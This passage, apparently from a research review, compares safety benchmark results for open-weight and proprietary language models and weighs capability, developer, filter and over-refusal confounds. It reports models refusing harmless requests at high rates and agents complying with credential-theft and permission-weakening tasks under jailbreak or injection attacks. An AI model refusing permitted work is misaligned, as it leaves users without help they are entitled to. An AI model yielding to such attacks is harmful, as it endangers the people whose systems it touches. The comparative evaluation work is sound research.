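A gap therefore remains, but it is much smaller for openly malicious requests than for tasks where the model has to recognise the danger itself. Some of the American comparison models, such as Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, were more capable than GLM-5.2, so the results don't isolate how it compares with Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.2.

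CAISI measured the capability of the newest American models with their providers' outer safeguards switched off, so that refusals would not lower the scores. It switched those safeguards back on for the safety tests. It ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, with only the safety training built into the model. The remaining gap is therefore between one company's model without outer safeguards and other companies' complete products.

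SaferAI, a safety non-profit, reached a starker result for the same model. It found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. GLM-5.2 refused none of the risky tasks in either field, while Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish testing its cyber abilities.

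CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 refuses most openly malicious requests seems to conflict with this. The most likely explanation is the wording of the tasks, since CAISI saw no refusals when the tasks had no openly malicious purpose. SaferAI's trouble with Opus 4.7 shows that refusals can make it impossible to match two models by capability.

Strong refusals aren't universal among proprietary models either. The Next Web also reports that the research group FAR.AI found hundreds of jailbreaks that worked across many kinds of request on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

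In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry puts Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, at the level the best proprietary models had reached six to seven months earlier. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found its safeguards much easier to get around than those of Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, and tested the Claude models with safeguards in place.

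## What other differences between the two groups could explain the gap?

Matching models by capability doesn't remove the other differences between the two groups. Open-weight and proprietary models come from largely different developers, and many proprietary models run behind filters that don't come with a downloaded open-weight model. Some models also score as safe partly because they refuse harmless requests.

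### Differences between developers

In an audit of agent-safety benchmarks, Wang and colleagues found that developers still differed in safety after they adjusted for capability. They took the seven developers with at least three models each, 33 models in all, and ranked the models by safety. They then removed the part of each rank that capability predicted and measured how much the remainders clustered by developer. The effect size was 0.34 for avoiding misaligned acts such as blackmail and 0.57 for refusal under attack. No single developer accounts for these results, since leaving out one at a time still gave 0.27 to 0.39 for misaligned acts and 0.41 to 0.69 for refusals.

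This effect size is the share of the variation that lies between developers, corrected for chance. For *n* models from *k* developers,

effect size = 1 − (1 − share between developers) × (*n* − 1) / (*n* − *k*)

The effect size is around 0 if developers differ no more than they would by chance. Suppose two developers have three models each. If one developer's models rank 1, 2 and 3 and the other's rank 4, 5 and 6, differences between the developers account for 77 percent of the variation in rank, and the effect size is 0.71. If the ranks are 1, 2 and 4 against 3, 5 and 6, the share is 47 percent and the effect size is 0.33. So a value of 0.34 means models cluster by developer, with a fair amount of mixing.

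Part of this developer effect could be a gap between open-weight and proprietary models, because the seven developers' models include both kinds. The two effects are hard to separate. When each developer releases only one kind of model, the developer determines whether the model is open-weight, so a regression that gives every developer its own average cannot estimate the gap.

A researcher could compare the developers' averages instead, but then the sample size is the number of developers. Suppose three developers are proprietary and four are open-weight. There are 35 ways to pick three developers out of seven, so the three proprietary ones would take the top three places by chance about 3 percent of the time. If they came first, second and fourth, with an open-weight developer third, the probability of a result at least that favourable to the proprietary side would be 2 in 35, or about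 6 percent. A single exception would therefore make the gap statistically doubtful, and testing more models from the same seven developers wouldn't help.

Developers also seem to differ in how safety changes with capability. Among Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, the more capable ones tended to be better at refusing under attack, with correlations of 0.67 and 0.64. At Google, Meta and Mistral, the correlation was −0.40. With four to eight models per developer, any of these figures could be due to chance. If the differences are real, though, the usual regression is misspecified because it uses the same slope for every developer.

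By contrast, Nakao and Takemoto's hospital-robot study found practically no remaining variation between four open-weight model families after adjusting for size and release date. They warn that four families are too few to settle the matter. Their finding is also hard to reconcile with aiXamine's results, in which Qwen3.5 with 4 billion parameters refused far more jailbreaks than Llama 3.3 with 70 billion.

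### Open-weight and proprietary models from the same company

Comparing open-weight and proprietary models from the same company helps rule out differences between companies as an explanation. The closest pair is probably OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, published in August 2025, and its proprietary o4-mini. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), gpt-oss-120b came close to o4-mini in reasoning, coding and tool use. It scored 81 percent on general questions in 14 languages, compared with 85 percent for o4-mini.

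The table uses the scores in the model card. The first row is an average over 11 categories of harm, and the second is an average over 4. Higher scores are better except in the last row.

| Test | gpt-oss-120b | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No unsafe content in realistic conversations | 88% | 83% |
| No unsafe content under known jailbreaks | 99% | 98% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | 87% | 82% |
| BBQ, disambiguated questions | 90% | 95% |
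| Keeping the system prompt secret | 83% | 99% |
| Obeying the system prompt when a user contradicts it | 78% | 92% |
| Facts about people, right answers | 30% | 36% |
| Facts about people, wrong answers | 49% | 36% |

The open-weight model matches or slightly beats the proprietary one on refusals. It does worse on factual recall, which OpenAI attributes to its smaller size, and this is the part of the gap we would expect capability or size to explain. It also follows the system prompt less reliably, which is more interesting because the two models are otherwise close and OpenAI trained both to rank instructions by their source. OpenAI says it doesn't know the cause.

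These are a developer's tests of its own models, but the weakness also appears on the b3 benchmark, where gpt-oss-120b was more vulnerable than even GPT-5 nano, the smallest model in OpenAI's proprietary GPT-5 family.

gpt-oss-120b did much worse when tested as an agent. In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), direct attacks against it succeeded 70 percent of the time and indirect attacks 33 percent. It was substantially less safe than the proprietary GPT-5.2 in the same agent software. It mostly resisted requests to generate illegal content, but it often complied with tasks that involved stealing credentials or weakening permissions when they looked like legitimate operations.

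*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* treats this as a difference in safety training between open-weight and proprietary models. That may be right, but GPT-5.2 came out four months after gpt-oss-120b, and a newer model from the same company may also have been better trained for agent tasks. Running o4-mini on the same tasks would be a better test.

Deniz and colleagues tested two such companies on the same benchmark. All scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is better.

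| Score | gpt-oss-120b (open-weight) | GPT-5 (proprietary) | Gemma 4 31B (open-weight) | Gemini 3 (proprietary) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding hallucination | 64.2 | 83.9 | 75.7 | 82.7 |
| Right answers on altered text | 66.3 | 71.6 | 75.2 | 77.2 |
| Answering harmless requests | 72.4 | 87.9 | 85.3 | 94.4 |
| Safe responses to harmful requests | 98.2 | 95.6 | 97.4 | 93.2 |
| Refusal under attack | 91.9 | 90.2 | 73.6 | 70.3 |
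| Privacy | 76.9 | 69.4 | 69.6 | 65.1 |
| Fairness | 72.9 | 68.8 | 79.0 | 76.7 |
| Overall, all nine scores | 78.7 | 81.8 | 80.0 | 80.6 |

At both OpenAI and Google, the proprietary model leads in the first three rows and trails in the next four. Two of its leads, on hallucination and altered text, are on tests that depend heavily on giving right answers, and the proprietary models here are probably more capable. Neither proprietary model does better than its company's open-weight model on harmful requests, with or without a jailbreak. This result calls for some caution because gpt-oss-120b also served as a judge for some of these tests.

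The result in the privacy row depends on which generation of proprietary model is compared. gpt-oss-120b is 7.5 points ahead of GPT-5 but 14 points behind its predecessor, GPT-4o, which scored 91.1. Deniz and colleagues found that privacy scores fell between generations in five of seven model families. Comparing models from one developer therefore doesn't hold everything about their training constant.

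In the hospital-robot study, Nakao and Takemoto report an average violation rate of 64.4 percent for Google's open-weight Gemma models and 28.0 percent for its proprietary Gemini models. Size must explain some of this 36-point gap. The Gemma group includes a model with only 1 billion parameters that broke the rules more than 80 percent of the time, and Gemma's rates vary far more than Gemini's, with standard deviations of 25 and 8 points respectively.

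The regression in the same study gives a rough idea of how much size could explain. Among open-weight models, a standard deviation of size was worth 10.5 points, so size alone would need

36.4 / 10.5 ≈ 3.5

standard deviations to close the gap. If one standard deviation is again a fourfold difference, the typical Gemini model would have to be more than 100 times as large as the typical Gemma model. The Pro models might be, but the cheaper Flash models probably aren't. Size is then likely to explain a good part of the 36 points and leave some over.

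Reasoning may account for some of the remaining gap. Nakao and Takemoto turned it off for every model except the Gemini Pro ones, where Google doesn't let users turn it off. Comparing the largest Gemma models with Gemini Flash, all without reasoning, would be a fairer test.

The Qwen models in both studies are open-weight, so neither study shows what happens at Alibaba, which keeps some of its models proprietary.

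### Filters and other safeguards

Proprietary models lead on b3, but Bazinska and colleagues warn that the comparison is partly between filtered services and bare models. An outsider can't tell how much of a closed service's behaviour comes from its model and how much from the parts around it, which Michaelov and colleagues call the credit assignment problem. Providers can also change these parts without announcing it, so a capability test in March and a safety test in June may not measure the same system.

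The most direct way to measure a filter's effect is to test the same weights with and without it. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports this test for two of DeepSeek's open-weight models. The company's service checks each conversation for risky keywords, sends any matches to DeepSeek-V3 with a set of safety standards, and withdraws answers that break those standards.

DeepSeek wrote 1,120 test questions, half in Chinese and half in English, and used GPT-4o to sort the responses into unsafe answers, refusals and safe answers. The last column below is 100 minus the other two.

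| System | Unsafe | Refused | Safe answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 alone | 25.2% | 5.6% | 69.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 with filter | 8.5% | 27.3% | 64.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 alone | 17.6% | 8.1% | 74.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 with filter | 5.3% | 25.4% | 69.3% |
| Qwen2.5 72B (open-weight) | 13.8% | 5.4% | 80.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (proprietary) | 10.7% | 3.6% | 85.7% |
| o1 (proprietary) | 9.0% | 50.4% | 40.6% |
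| GPT-4o (proprietary) | 22.0% | 17.1% | 60.9% |

The three proprietary models gave unsafe answers 14 percent of the time on average. DeepSeek-R1 did 11 points worse than that without a filter and 5 points better with one. The weights were the same both times, so a filter alone can reverse a raw gap.

The filter had an even larger effect on HarmBench, a public test of harmful requests. DeepSeek-R1 scored 35.0 without the filter and 89.3 with it, while the three proprietary models averaged 80.0. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, much of the low score came from requests for copyrighted material such as song lyrics.

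The filter also withdrew some answers that were fine, which lowered the share of safe answers by 5 percentage points for both DeepSeek models. The filter may help less on other questions, since DeepSeek designed both the filter and the 1,120 questions.

Filters can also block a large share of a test's inputs without the tester intending it. In *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek-R1 gave ten times as many unsafe responses as OpenAI's o3-mini, but a safeguard rejected 44.8 percent of the test inputs, apparently before o3-mini received them. If DeepSeek-R1's unsafe responses were spread evenly over all the inputs, the ratio on the 55.2 percent that o3-mini answered would be 10 × 0.552 ≈ 5.5. The ratio would be smaller if the safeguard mainly caught the inputs that DeepSeek-R1 handled worst. The models probably still differ, but the tenfold figure overstates the difference.

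But filters don't explain the whole gap. Deniz and colleagues left the providers' filters on, and GPT-4o still scored only 51.4 for refusal under attack. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 also had filters, which the open-weight models from their own companies lacked, but were no better at refusing than those models. Filters that look for harmful content are also unlikely to explain a gap in factual accuracy or calibration.

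Few outsiders can switch off a proprietary provider's safeguards, but anyone can add a filter to an open-weight model. Testing each open-weight model with and without a standard filter would show how much of a gap in refusals a filter could close. *DeepSeek-R1* includes the full instructions for its reviewing model and recommends that anyone else running DeepSeek-R1 as a service build something similar.

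### Safety scores that come from refusing too much

In aiXamine, Claude 3.5 scored highest for responding safely to harmful requests (99.3), but it also refused about one in three harmless ones. Across all 121 models, Deniz and colleagues found that those better at answering harmless requests tended to be worse at refusing under attack (correlation −0.39).

In the hospital-robot study, violations and wrongful refusals were nearly uncorrelated across all the models, but strongly negatively correlated within single families, at −0.89 for the seven Claude models and −0.82 for the seven Gemini models. This trade-off doesn't show in the overall figure because some weak models do badly on both counts. Llama 3.2 3B refused 57 percent of the harmless instructions, more than any other model, and like every other Llama model in the study, it broke the rules more than 60 percent of the time. The Claude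 models are all fairly good at recognising harm, so they differ more in how cautious they are.

A simple calculation gives an idea of how much caution could matter. Assume that a model refuses harmful instructions at random as often as it refuses harmless ones. Without those random refusals, its violation rate would be

violation rate / (1 − rate of wrongful refusal)

Over-refusal could explain a large part of the lead for some Gemini models but very little of it for Claude. If a model had the Gemini family's average violation rate and Gemini 2.5 Flash's 46.3 percent wrongful refusals, removing those refusals would raise its violation rate to 52 percent, erasing more than half of its lead over the open-weight average of 69 percent. For Claude, even assuming the 33.5 percent wrongful refusals of Claude Opus 4.6, the same adjustment would raise the family's average only from 13.5 to 20 percent.

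Wang and colleagues ran a similar check on AgentHarm, the test of harmful multi-step tasks. Across 17 models, the correlation between AgentHarm safety and how often a model refused harmless requests was −0.01. Most models rarely refused harmless requests, except Claude 3 Haiku and o3-mini (30 percent for o3-mini). Both are proprietary and near the top for AgentHarm safety, so these refusals could still distort a comparison that depends on either model.

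Over-refusal can make open-weight models look safer too. In aiXamine, OpenAI's and Google's open-weight models refused more harmless requests than their proprietary ones, by 15.5 and 9.1 points respectively. The same caution may explain some of gpt-oss-120b's small lead over GPT-5 in refusing harmful requests. Researchers could control for this by using paired harmless requests, like Nakao and Takemoto's, and comparing only models that refuse them equally often.
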